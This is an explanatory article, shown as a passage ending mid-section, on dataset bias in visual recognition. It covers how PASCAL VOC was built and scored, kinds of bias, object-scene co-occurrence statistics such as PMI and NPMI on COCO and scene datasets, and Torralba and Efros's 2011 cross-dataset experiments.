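# Dataset bias and co-occurrence in visual recognition: why object categories inherit their usual scenes

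## What does it mean for an image dataset to be biased?

In computer vision, dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images in a dataset and the part of the visual world that the dataset should represent. Researchers use datasets both to train object-recognition models and to test them, so a model can learn a bias that testing does not reveal. One much-studied bias concerns where objects appear. People mostly photograph cows in pastures and boats on water, so a model trained on their photographs may treat the pasture as part of the evidence for a cow and miss a cow on a beach.

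### Training and testing a model

A labelled image dataset is a collection of images with a record of what each one shows. The PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly object recognition contest that began in 2005, is a well-documented example. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2010) describes how annotators built the 2007 edition from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They drew a box around every object from twenty categories, such as car, sheep, chair and person, for a total of 24,640 objects in 9,963 images.

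Such a dataset supports two tasks. In classification, a model decides whether an image contains, say, a car. In detection, it finds each car and draws a box around it. The VOC organisers accepted a box if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels. Many of the 2007 classifiers described an image by sorting small patches of it into a fixed set of visual types and counting how often each type occurred. The counts included the road and the sky as well as the car, and the label "car" applied to the whole image, so the algorithm had to learn which patches mattered. Most of the detectors ran a classifier on rectangular windows of many sizes and positions across the image. Today's neural networks learn their own visual features, but a label for a whole image still doesn't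 specify which pixels it refers to.

A model is tested on images it was not trained on. The PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset had 5,011 images for training and 4,952 for testing, and the organisers withheld the test labels until the contest was over. They had released the test labels in 2005, and some teams tried many settings on the test images and reported only their best result.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it misleads when a category is rare. Sheep appear in 97 of the 4,952 test images, so a classifier that always answers "no sheep" is 98% accurate. The VOC organisers used average precision (AP) instead. For AP, the classifier ranks all test images by its confidence that they contain the category. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that contain the category, and recall is the share of all images containing the category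 that have appeared so far.

Suppose a classifier ranks five images, two of which show a cow, and places the cows first and third. After the first image, precision is 1 and recall is one half; after the third, precision is two thirds and recall is 1. The organisers took the highest precision at or above each of eleven levels of recall (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and averaged the values. Here six values are 1 and five are two thirds, so AP is about 85 out of 100. AP also depends on how common the category is. In 2007 a random ranking scored 43.4 for "person" and 5.8 for "train", so the same AP can be poor for one category and good for another.

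No choice of score helps if the test images share the bias of the training images. They usually do, because dataset builders tend to gather one pool of images and split it at random. If 90% of the cows in the pool stand on grass, about 90% will in both the training and test sets. A classifier that has learnt to spot grass will label most of the test images correctly.

The first PASCAL challenge happened to provide a check for dataset bias because it had two test sets, one from the same sources as the training images and one from new sources, including Google image search and local photographs. The twelve teams did worse on the second. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which a classifier was trained and tested on the background alone. The background was often enough to tell the category on the first test set, but it was much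 less useful on the second, where the classifier did about as well as chance for bicycles. The experiment did not settle the paper's question, "is it the object, or its background, which is recognized?", because a classifier given the whole image may not rely on the background even when the background would suffice, and features from the object alone gave the best results in the same study. But it did show that the first test set would not have exposed a classifier that relied on the background.

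### Four ways for bias to get in

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, sorted the causes into four kinds, and their terms have stuck.

Selection bias comes from which images the builders gather. Torralba and Efros give the example of keyword searches, which return only particular types of picture. In one small case, the VOC dataset ended up with too many Christmas trees because its organisers collected photographs in January 2007 and Flickr listed the newest first. The next year, they added random dates to their searches. Dropping the keywords would not have helped, because a random draw from Flickr was overwhelmingly photographs of parties.

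Capture bias comes from how people take pictures. They almost always put the object in the centre. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for images of a "mug", nearly every mug had its handle on the right. Dataset builders can correct the handle bias by adding mirror images, but this also reverses any writing in the picture.

Label bias comes from category definitions that differ between datasets or labellers. One person may label as "grass" what another labels "lawn", and a model trained on the first person's labels will score lower on the second person's images for answers that are not really wrong. To reduce this bias, the VOC organisers brought all their annotators together in Leeds, gave them written guidelines and checked on them as they worked.

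The fourth kind, negative set bias, concerns the images that don't contain the object. A classifier for cars also needs images without cars, which have to represent everything else in the world. Any dataset can hold only a tiny sample of that, and samples differ. Torralba and Efros asked whether "not car" in PASCAL means the same as "not car" in MSRC, a dataset from Microsoft Research. According to *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), the negatives differ because each dataset may cover different categories. If the negatives include no buses, nothing in training forces the classifier to tell a bus from a car. Similarly, a boat classifier needs to see some water without boats. Torralba and Efros thought this kind of bias received the least attention of the four.

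These kinds of bias overlap. The mugs with right-facing handles turned up in a keyword search, so their uniformity could equally be attributed to selection bias. More importantly, Torralba and Efros remark in passing that capture bias might be much the same in every dataset, since photographers everywhere frame things alike. Comparing datasets would then fail to reveal it.

### Biased compared with what?

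A dataset is biased relative to some reference, which is hard to define. The reference depends on the observer, since, as Torralba and Efros point out, a wandering human and a wandering bird perceive quite different visual worlds. It also depends on the task. For object recognition, they choose the surroundings people typically encounter and the task of detecting common objects in them.

Even "people" may be too broad a category, since infants and adults can see different scenes. A conference abstract, *Infant egocentric scene statistics are simpler than adult egocentric and canonical natural scenes*, reports on images from head-mounted cameras worn by 96 infants and 20 adults in the United States. The infants' images were simpler than the adults'. About 95% of the roughly 100,000 images were taken indoors, whereas the images that vision scientists treat as standard natural scenes are of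 the outdoors.

Even if everyone agrees on the observer and the task, the visual world can only be measured by collecting images of it, which creates another dataset that may have biases of its own. Torralba and Efros concluded that a direct measurement was "not a viable option" and compared existing datasets with one another instead.

Even the most serious attempt to record what people see can't serve as a neutral measure of how common different scenes are. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (Greene, Balas and colleagues, 2024) contains 717 sessions, more than 200 hours of video, recorded by volunteers wearing cameras and eye trackers on their heads. The team sampled carefully and reports the limits. The project began during the Covid-19 pandemic, so many of the wearers were the researchers themselves, their trainees and people in their "pandemic bubbles". Wearers chose what to record. The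 only work recorded was office work at a computer, because other jobs raised privacy or safety problems. Americans spend over three hours a day on sedentary entertainment such as television, but the team deliberately recorded less of it than that because hours of screens look alike. Nearly one in five sessions (135) show the same quarter-mile path around a pond at Bates College in Maine. These decisions are sensible for a study of human vision.

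In practice, claims of dataset bias nearly always rest on comparing one dataset with another. Such a comparison can show that at least one of them misrepresents the world, but not which one or by how much, and it cannot reveal a bias they share.

Bias here means that a dataset is an unrepresentative sample of the visual world, which isn't directly a matter of fairness. In everyday talk, a "biased" dataset is one that underrepresents some group of people or repeats stereotypes about them. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) distinguishes this social sense from representativeness with the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but a very poor sample of the world. The two kinds of bias can overlap. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) lists the neglect of some geographical regions among social biases, and a dataset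 with that fault will also give a poor idea of what kitchens and streets look like.

### Each dataset against the last

Torralba and Efros describe a history in which each new image dataset was supposed to correct the faults of earlier ones.

The 1996 dataset COIL-100 was a move towards learning from pictures of real things, at a time when researchers worked from models of objects. Torralba and Efros say these were mostly models of staplers. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, its makers at Columbia University put a hundred objects on a motorised turntable against a black background and photographed them every five degrees. The images therefore contained no scene for a model to learn from, but they also didn't resemble ordinary photographs.

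Researchers who wanted richer images turned to Corel, a series of commercial stock photographs on themed CDs, and background scenes again affected the results. Westerveld and de Vries (2003), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Generative Probabilistic Image Retrieval Model on 'Easy' Data*, gave their system one photograph at a time and scored how well it found others from the same CD. "Arabian Horses" was among the best of 39 themes, with a mean AP of 31 against 12 overall. But the photographs on a CD often came from one or a few locations, and when the researchers searched with only parts of a horse picture, they saw that the system was matching the green grass in the background.

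Caltech-101 replaced the professionals' photographs with pictures of 101 object categories that its makers found through Google and cleaned by hand. Its objects sat in the centre, in stock poses, with little clutter around them. Ponce and colleagues, whose 2006 critique was aimed mainly at Caltech-101, showed this by averaging all the images of a category pixel by pixel. Varied images would have blurred into an even grey, but many of the categories were still easy to recognise in the averages. Published recognition rates on Caltech-101 had climbed from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. Ponce and colleagues doubted that this meant better models of objects, because the three leading methods had little in common and researchers had had years to tune their settings to the same images.

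In response to earlier datasets, PASCAL VOC used cluttered, everyday photographs and, more importantly, set stricter rules for training and testing. ImageNet (2009) was created because earlier datasets were too small, and it grew to over a million images in a thousand categories. It also changed how researchers used datasets. After 2012, as Liu and He recount, they began to train neural networks on ImageNet first and then adapt them to other tasks, so any bias in ImageNet can affect those tasks too. Torralba and Efros, writing just before that change, saw some progress in this history but also "a bit of a vicious cycle", in which the community rejected datasets for their biases and then built new ones with much the same biases in another form.

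### Two claims to keep apart

Two different complaints recur in this history. One is that datasets differ from one another, so they cannot all be faithful samples of the same world. The other is that models use scenes as evidence for objects. Writers often conflate the two, which is easy to do given how the term "dataset bias" is now used. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), for instance, applies it to any skew towards certain concepts, including a background or second object that tends to appear with a category within a single dataset. Under the definition used here, such a skew is a bias only if it is not also found in the world. Most cows do stand on grass, so a dataset that shows them there may be accurate.

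Datasets can differ in ways unrelated to scenes. If the mugs in one collection have their handles on the right and those in another have them on the left, a model could tell the two collections apart without learning anything about kitchens. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that models can tell large web collections apart largely by traces of the images' original resolution. These traces survive resizing and have nothing to do with what the pictures show.

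The reverse also happens. Everingham and colleagues examined the images that the 2007 classifiers had mistaken for chairs, and the five ranked highest were all indoor scenes where one would expect a chair. Only one contained a sofa, the object most like a chair. None of the top-ranked correct images was a close-up of a chair on its own, although the dataset had such images, and the classifiers did very poorly when chairs filled most of the picture. The organisers thought the classifiers had probably learnt the surroundings of chairs more than the chairs themselves. They based this on individual images from the same Flickr pool as the training set, without comparing a second dataset.

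## How strongly do objects and scenes go together in photographs?

A classifier can learn to associate chairs with their surroundings only if those surroundings are similar across training photographs. Researchers measure this regularity by counting co-occurrences, which are images in a dataset where two given things appear together. Counting is simple once someone has labelled the images, but the results are easy to misread.

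### From counts to scores

In an invented dataset of 10,000 images, 400 show a boat, 2,000 show water and 360 show both. The conditional probability of water given a boat, written P(water | boat), is the share of boat images that also show water, which is 360 out of 400, or 0.90. P(boat | water) is the share of water images that also show a boat, which is 360 out of 2,000, or 0.18. The two probabilities differ because five times as many images show water as show a boat.

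Someone who sees water and guesses "boat" will therefore be wrong 82% of the time, even though nearly every boat is on water. Water raises the probability of a boat from 4% in the whole dataset to 18%, but it is still weak evidence. The absence of water is much more informative, since only 40 of the 8,000 images without water (0.5%) show a boat.

Raw counts are misleading when one of the two things is very common. Suppose half of the 10,000 images show a person, including 200 of the 400 boat images. Suppose also that 50 images show a buoy, 45 of them with a boat. Boats then appear with people far more often than with buoys, even though about 200 images would show both a boat and a person if the two were unrelated. Conditional probability has the same problem, since P(person | boat) is 0.50 and P(buoy | boat) is only 0.11. Real datasets also contain very common categories. In ADE20K, which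 has labels for both objects and scenes, walls appear in 11,559 of the 19,290 images that *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context* (2020) analyses, so almost any indoor object will share many images with a wall.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

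Here P(x, y) is the share of images that contain both x and y. For boats and people, the ratio is 0.02 / (0.04 × 0.5) = 1, so the PMI is log 1 = 0. For boats and water, the ratio is 0.036 / (0.04 × 0.2) = 4.5, which gives a PMI of about 1.50 with natural logarithms. For boats and buoys, the ratio is 22.5 and the PMI is about 3.11.

Co-occurrence probabilities can also come from text. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) describes pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores for pairs of image labels, based on how often the two labels appeared within 20 words of each other in a few billion web documents. Keyboard and monitor scored higher than keyboard and street.

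PMI has an awkward scale, however. Two things that always appear together score −log P(x, y), which is larger the rarer they are. If they share the same 1,000 of the 10,000 images, they score 2.3; if they share a single image and appear nowhere else, they score 9.2. Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides by this maximum:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−log P(x, y))

The result is 1 for things that always appear together and 0 for things that appear together as often as chance predicts, and it approaches −1 for things that almost never do. Boats and water score 1.50 / 3.32, or about 0.45, and boats and buoys score about 0.58.

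NPMI is the same in both directions, so the 0.45 doesn't show the difference between 0.90 and 0.18. It also gives a perfect score to two rare objects that happen to share one image, so anyone who uses it has to set a minimum count.

### What the counts show

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced a dataset of everyday photographs in which online workers outlined the objects from a fixed list of categories. A COCO image contains 3.5 of these categories on average, compared with fewer than two in PASCAL VOC, so COCO offers more pairs of categories that appear together to count.

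*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computed normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) for every pair of 80 COCO categories over 117,266 training images. NPMI measures how strongly two categories go together after correcting for how common each one is. This correction was essential because people appear with almost everything in COCO and toasters with almost nothing. Toasters score high with microwaves and low with cars, and they never appear with giraffes. The researchers then ranked each category's partners by score. They called the top fifth typical, provided the pair shared at least five training images, and the bottom fifth atypical, and used both groups to test recognition models.

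Conditional probabilities are easier to picture than NPMI. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, published counts for twenty pairs in COCO-Stuff, which adds labels for surfaces and materials such as road and snow to the COCO images. These are five of them, from 82,783 training images:

| Object | Context | Images with both | Images with the object but not the context | P(context \| object) |
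|---|---|---|---|---|
| skis | person | 2,180 | 29 | 0.99 |
| bus | road | 2,283 | 507 | 0.82 |
| car | road | 5,794 | 2,806 | 0.67 |
| cup | dining table | 3,186 | 3,140 | 0.50 |
| toaster | ceiling | 60 | 91 | 0.40 |

More images contain both a cup and a dining table than contain both skis and a person. But half the images with cups have no dining table, while almost all the images with skis include a person. The twenty object-context pairs are not a fair sample of COCO, because an earlier team chose pairs where a trained model became much less confident about the object when the context was missing.

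Counting how often objects appear in each kind of place requires photographs with labels for both. *Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) used 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of place, from bathrooms to mountains. Over several months, four people outlined 48,167 objects in them with the annotation tool LabelMe. After Greene merged misspellings and synonyms, 617 kinds of object remained, including sky and sand.

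Boats show the same asymmetry in these photographs as in the invented example. Only 17% of the coast photographs contain a boat, but 62% of the photographs with a boat are of coasts. Similarly, 67% of the offices contain a keyboard, and every keyboard is in an office. Chairs show the reverse pattern. They are in 98% of the dining rooms, but also in 99% of the conference rooms and 89% of the offices, so a chair does little to identify the room. People tend to confuse how common an object is in a scene with how strongly it indicates that scene. Greene notes that psychologists had chosen a sand castle as the object that belongs on a beach, although most beaches have none.

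Most of the 617 kinds of object appear in only a few of the 16 kinds of place, and 48% appear in just one. Only walls appear in all 16. This is partly because nearly a quarter of the kinds of object occur only once in the dataset, so they can't appear in more than one place. But just over half of those found in only one kind of place occur at least twice. Only 9% of all possible pairs of kinds of object ever appear together in a photograph.

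Taken together, the objects in a photograph are usually enough to identify the kind of place it shows. Greene trained a simple classifier on only the objects in each photograph and their counts, and it picked the correct one of 16 kinds of place 92% of the time. Single objects are much less reliable. Given only the largest object, the probability of the correct place is 0.32 on average.

An object-recognition model that uses the scene infers in the opposite direction, from place to object, and that association is weaker. On average, only about seven kinds of object appear in at least half the photographs of a given indoor place. For natural landscapes the average is 2.5, including things like sky and trees. Knowing that a photograph shows a coast is good evidence that it contains ocean, weak evidence that it contains a boat, and very strong evidence that it doesn't contain an indoor object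 such as a toaster.

### What the world contributes and what collecting adds

All these figures describe datasets. They depend on where objects are in the world, and also on which views of them somebody photographs and keeps:

P(scene | object) in the dataset ∝ P(scene | object) in the world × K(scene, object)

K is the chance that someone photographs the object in that scene and the picture ends up in the dataset. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One multiplies the two numbers for each scene, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

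Suppose that cows stand on pasture 80% of the time, and that a cow on pasture is three times as likely to be photographed and kept in the dataset as a cow elsewhere. Weighting each share by that likelihood gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for pasture and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for everywhere else, so the dataset shows 2.4 / 2.6, or 92%, of its cows on pasture. The share of cows elsewhere falls from one in five to one in thirteen. Nobody could recover the original 80% from the 92% without knowing how much more likely cows on pasture were to be photographed and kept. The dataset would look the same if cows spent only half their time on pasture but were twelve times as likely to be photographed and kept there.

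How strongly objects and scenes go together is hard to measure because it depends on pictures that nobody took, but the way a dataset was built gives some idea. Lin and colleagues, who built COCO, wanted objects in natural surroundings, and found that a Flickr search for "dog" tended to return photos of large, centred dogs. They therefore searched for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for objects together with one of 40 kinds of scene, and had workers remove posed-looking images. As a result, only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, against more than 60% in ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. But some of the dogs in COCO are near cars because of these searches. Lin and colleagues also picked the 40 scenes because they often co-occurred with the objects, which probably made the usual pairings even more common.

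In a dataset organised by scene, the builders decide how many photographs of each place to include. That choice affects P(scene | object) much more directly than P(object | scene). If Greene had included twice as many coast photographs of the same sort, 17% of them would still have contained a boat, but the share of boat photographs taken on coasts would have risen from 62% to about 77%. The finding that every cow was in open country is even less informative, because the 16 kinds of place did not include a farmyard. Larger datasets have the same problem. For example, the ADE20K photographs in *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context* include 2,241 of streets but only five of stone circles.

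The source of the photographs also matters. Greene's indoor photographs came largely from estate agents' websites, which may be why two thirds of the dining rooms contain a bouquet. *VizWiz-FewShot* (2022), a dataset of photographs taken by people with visual impairments, has 2.29 co-occurrences per image, compared with 8.87 in COCO. The two datasets label different categories, so the photographers don't account for all of the gap. But the most common pairs in VizWiz-FewShot include person with sock and person with rug, which sound like things someone might photograph at home for a practical reason.

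Even at a fixed spot, a photographer chooses where to point the camera. At most of the 810 locations in *Places in the Wild* (Greene, 2026), a camera on a tripod took a picture every five degrees around a full circle, plus a dozen at different heights of view. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigned each picture to one of 260 kinds of place. Nearly every direction in fabric shops got the same label, while the labels in art schools were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 17 kinds of place. Some of that variety must come from CLIP's mistakes, but much of an art school presumably doesn't look like one. A photographer who wants a picture of an art school will point the camera at the easels, so objects in a photograph collection will tend to have more recognisable surroundings than they have for someone walking past.

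Greene compared the main set with 1,220 photographs that LabelMe users had uploaded, many apparently of their own kitchens, offices and streets. The two sets were very similar in how often each object appeared in each kind of place. This makes it less likely that the figures are peculiar to estate agents' photographs, but both sets contain only places that somebody thought worth photographing and sharing.

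Gairola and colleagues found less agreement when they recomputed NPMI for the same 80 categories on Objects365, which has 1.7 million training images. They measured how much each category's partners overlapped between the two datasets, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap averaged 0.64 for typical partners and 0.44 for atypical ones. Typical partners are thus fairly stable between the two datasets, but atypical ones depend a good deal on which dataset is used, probably because NPMI for rare pairs is estimated from few images.

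### What the counts leave out

The COCO matrix records only whether two categories share an image, not how many objects there are or where they are. *Seeing without Looking* (2019) does count objects, and calculates, for example, the expected number of chairs in an image that contains at least one table. Unlike NPMI, this measure also changes when the two categories are swapped.

Leaving out position may lose little information. When Greene gave the scene classifier the quarter of the photograph each object was in, accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Most objects appeared in similar positions whatever the scene, and the extra detail quadrupled the number of features without adding any photographs to train on. But quarters are too coarse to distinguish a telephone on a table from one beside it, and Greene suggests that a telephone on the table is a sign of a conference room.

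Co-occurrence counts also leave out size and texture. A boat counts once whether it fills the frame or is barely visible on the horizon, though the two images contain very different amounts of boat and water. The label "grass" covers both a mown lawn and a dry hillside. A recognition model receives the pixels, so it may pick up regularities in the colour or texture of backgrounds that a list of labels would not show.

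Co-occurrence counts omit anything that annotators didn't label. Greene's annotators deliberately skipped anything visible through a window or in a mirror. One version of SUN, a dataset built around scene types, has 5,447 items without a scene label, according to *Zero-shot object prediction using semantic scene knowledge* (2016). COCO's builders left out sky, street and grass because they wanted objects with clear boundaries. The 80-category matrix therefore has no row for grass, so it omits the cow on grass, the best-known example of an object tied to a scene. Gairola and colleagues show a bird as the cow's typical partner.

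Most published counts are of pairs of objects rather than of objects and their scenes. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) uses object-pair counts from COCO, ADE20K and Visual Genome, although ADE20K also has scene labels. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) define pointwise mutual information (PMI) between an object and its scene, but the scores they plot are between a person's gender and nearby objects.

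Pairs of objects can stand in for scenes when both belong to the same place, as toasters and microwaves belong to kitchens. Pairs are harder to interpret when one object uses the other. Skis appear with people because people wear them, and with snow because people ski on it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier team's selection with their own model, they got snow instead of person as the context for skis.

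## What did the cross-dataset tests of 2011 find?

Co-occurrence counts describe one dataset at a time. To compare datasets, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one, tested them on another, and used the drop in score to measure how much the two differed.

In 2011, Torralba and Efros used the methods of the time, in which researchers designed visual features by hand and the learning algorithm only set their weights. Current models would score much higher. But Torralba and Efros based their conclusions on the differences between scores. They put little faith in the absolute scores because their protocol differed from the usual one for each dataset.

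### Name That Dataset

The first experiment began as a game. Players saw three images from each of twelve datasets and had to match each set of images to its dataset's name, which should be very hard if every dataset is a fair sample of the same visual world. Most people in Torralba and Efros's laboratories got more than 75% right. When the game was played at the conference where the paper was presented, the vision researcher Lana Lazebnik got everything right. A typical image is harder to recognise than these scores suggest, because the game used the images that a classifier had found easiest to place, and the players knew the field.

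Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve datasets a random image came from. They trained it on 1,000 images from each dataset and tested it on 300 others from each, repeating the test 20 times. They tried four ways of describing an image: a tiny grey thumbnail, the same thumbnail in colour, a summary of its overall layout, and a count of small patches sorted by the directions of their edges. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features. The best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising when the training images ran out.

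The classifier tended to confuse datasets of the same type, and it often mixed up Caltech-101 with its successor, Caltech-256. Some datasets, such as SUN09 and LabelMe, are scene-centric and mostly show whole places with many things in them. Others, such as ImageNet and Caltech-101, are object-centric and mostly show one thing. So part of what the classifier had learnt was what the builders had set out to collect. A classifier can tell a dataset of city streets from a dataset of household objects even if both are well made.

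To control for this, Torralba and Efros cut out the cars from five datasets and repeated the test on the cut-outs alone. The classifier named the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars that were easiest to classify showed some of the reasons. Those from Caltech-101 tended to be shown from the side, those from ImageNet tended to be racing cars, and those from PASCAL were shown from unusual angles. The cars in SUN09 and LabelMe looked alike, except that small objects often hid part of a LabelMe car.

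Neural networks have since made it even easier to tell which dataset an image came from, as Liu and He found on much larger datasets. But being able to tell datasets apart doesn't show that their differences do any harm. A car detector might work equally well on side views and racing cars, so Torralba and Efros needed a different test to find out whether the differences hurt performance.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

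In 2011 almost nobody trained a recognition model on one dataset and tested it on another, which Torralba and Efros called the biggest warning sign of all. They did it with six datasets that had two categories in common, car and person. For classification, they trained on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, described each image by counts of visual patch types, and tested on 50 images with the object and 1,000 without. These are the AP scores for cars:

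| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
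| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 | 26.8 |

Each row shows one classifier's scores on the six test sets, and each column compares the six classifiers on the same test set. The diagonal, from 28.2 at the top left to 68.4 at the bottom right, shows each classifier's score on its home dataset. A random ranking would score about 5.

The Caltech-101 row shows the largest drop, 73%. Its classifier scored 96.9 on Caltech-101 but averaged 26.7 on the other datasets. The Caltech-101 images were as uniform as Ponce and colleagues had complained, so a classifier could do very well on them without learning to handle the variety in other datasets. Torralba and Efros wrote that researchers should have retired the dataset long before.

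PASCAL's drop was the smallest, from 35.2 to 32.6, or 7%. This makes the PASCAL classifier look more robust than it was. It scored only 10.1 on SUN09, and its average was high because Caltech-101, ImageNet and MSRC were easier for it than PASCAL itself. A row average depends both on how well the classifier generalises and on how hard the other test sets are. For the same reason, two of the person classifiers scored higher on the other datasets than on their own.

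Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem because the test images stay the same. On SUN09, the classifier trained on SUN09 scored 28.2, and the five trained on other datasets averaged 10.6. On PASCAL, the classifier trained on PASCAL scored 35.2 and the others averaged 22.7, although the one trained on ImageNet scored 36.0.

Across all six datasets, the mean score for cars was 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones, a drop of 48%. Each test set counts equally towards both means, so differences in difficulty don't explain the drop. Without Caltech-101 and MSRC, the two datasets with the highest same-dataset scores, the means are 38.7 and 22.6, still a drop of 42%. Torralba and Efros remarked that a loss of this size would put the winner of the PASCAL contest near the bottom.

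For detection, they used a standard detector that describes each image window by the directions of the edges in it. They trained it on 100 cars and 1,000 windows without cars. The mean AP for cars fell from 72.4 on the dataset used for training to 44.8 on the other datasets. The paper reports a drop of 48%, the same figure as for classification, but its own means give 38%. For people, the drop was 36%.

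The detection results help test whether changes of scene explain the classifiers' losses, because a window that fits a car leaves out most of the road and nearly all of the sky. If classifiers failed on other datasets only because the scenes had changed, detectors should have kept most of their accuracy, but they lost 38% of it. The ten-point gap between that loss and the classifiers' 48% can't be attributed to scenes, however, because the two tasks also used different features, numbers of training images and mixtures of test images.

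Torralba and Efros argued that even a good algorithm is limited by its dataset. If a dataset contains only the rear ends of racing cars, no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. They also considered the argument that the algorithms were bad, since people learn to see in a limited environment too and still recognise things outside it.

Better algorithms have not eliminated the drops. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same neural-network detector separately on two datasets of everyday scenes and two of driving. On average, its score on a stricter version of AP fell from about 32 on the dataset it was trained on to 12 or 13 on the others. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers scored each pair of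 datasets only on the categories that both contain.

### Swapping the negatives

A detector can also fail by reporting cars where there are none. Torralba and Efros tested this separately by changing only the test negatives. As before, they trained a detector on each dataset's own cars and negatives. They tested it on cars from the same dataset, but drew the negatives from all six datasets combined. They kept the number of negatives the same so that chance performance would not change.

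The detectors for three datasets did clearly worse. AP fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL, drops of 16 to 20%. The cars were as familiar as before, so the detectors must have ranked some of the new negatives above real cars. The drops for people were similar, at 15 to 22%.

ImageNet's detector improved from 60.5 to 65.2, so the negatives imported from other datasets were evidently easier for it overall than ImageNet's own. Torralba and Efros attributed this to the great variety of ImageNet's negatives, which had prepared the detector for those in other datasets. Caltech-101 stayed at 97.7 and MSRC lost 6%, but they thought these two datasets were too easy to draw many conclusions from.

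So what a detector learns to treat as "not a car" depends on which dataset supplied the negative examples. This finding is more specific than the drops in the cross-dataset test, where the cars, the negatives and the labelling all changed at once. Torralba and Efros recommended that dataset builders borrow negatives from other datasets, which is much easier than collecting new cars.

### What is a borrowed car worth?

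Someone who needs a better car detector for PASCAL, and has run out of PASCAL cars to train it on, might add cars from LabelMe. Torralba and Efros worked out how much that would help. They wrote the score as a function of the number of training examples, n. If AP(i→j, n) is the score of a detector trained on n examples from dataset i and tested on dataset j, the sample value α of an example from i is the number for which

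AP(j→j, n) = AP(i→j, n/α)

A LabelMe car had a sample value, α, of 0.26 on the PASCAL test, so a detector trained on 100 PASCAL cars would do about as well as one trained on 100/0.26, or 385, LabelMe cars. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for n, dividing n by α shifts the curve sideways by a fixed distance. Torralba and Efros estimated α by finding the shift that best lined up the two curves.

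The value is so low because extra training examples bring diminishing returns. In the cross-dataset test, with 100 cars each, the LabelMe detector scored 40.8 on PASCAL and the PASCAL detector scored 62.1. More LabelMe cars would narrow the gap, but the score rose roughly with the logarithm of their number, so each further gain required multiplying the size of the training set. Torralba and Efros gave the example of starting with 1,250 PASCAL cars, where a modest improvement of perhaps ten points might take ten times as many. Reaching the same score with LabelMe cars alone would take about 50,000.

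All the sample values between different datasets were below 1. A SUN09 car was worth 0.91 of a LabelMe car on the LabelMe test, which fits the earlier observation that the two datasets' cars look alike. Cars from other datasets were worth nothing on the Caltech-101 test. The values also depended on direction. A PASCAL car was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet car on the ImageNet test, but an ImageNet car was worth only 0.40 of a PASCAL car on the PASCAL test. An example from another dataset could in principle be worth more than one from the test's own dataset, for instance if the other dataset were more varied. Torralba and Efros took the low values as evidence of strong biases in these datasets.

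Torralba and Efros concluded that existing datasets were "better than nothing, but not by much" for training algorithms to use in the real world. This goes further than their experiment, which measured how much training images from one dataset helped on other datasets, not in the real world.

Using a single sample value also assumes that the exchange rate is the same for 100 images as for 50,000. Torralba and Efros saw no sign of the curves flattening in the range they tested. In a similar experiment, *Exploring the Potential of Synthetic Data to Replace Real Data* (2024) measured how many images from the test domain were needed to match 20, 50, 100 or 200 images from a different one. More images from the other domain generally replaced more test-domain images, but at around 200 the gain slowed or reversed. If car detectors behave the same way, 50,000 LabelMe cars might not be enough.

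Researchers have since measured the value of data this way outside image recognition. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of training a language model on one kind of text as the extra amount of another kind it would have needed to perform as well without that training.

### The same tests with neural-network features

Within a few years, hand-designed features were obsolete. A neural network trained on ImageNet converts each image into thousands of numbers before classifying it, and researchers found that these numbers were excellent features for other tasks too. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tatiana Tommasi and three colleagues tested whether these features had solved or nearly solved the problem of dataset bias, as some earlier work seemed to imply. They compared the network's features with counts of 1,000 visual patch types.

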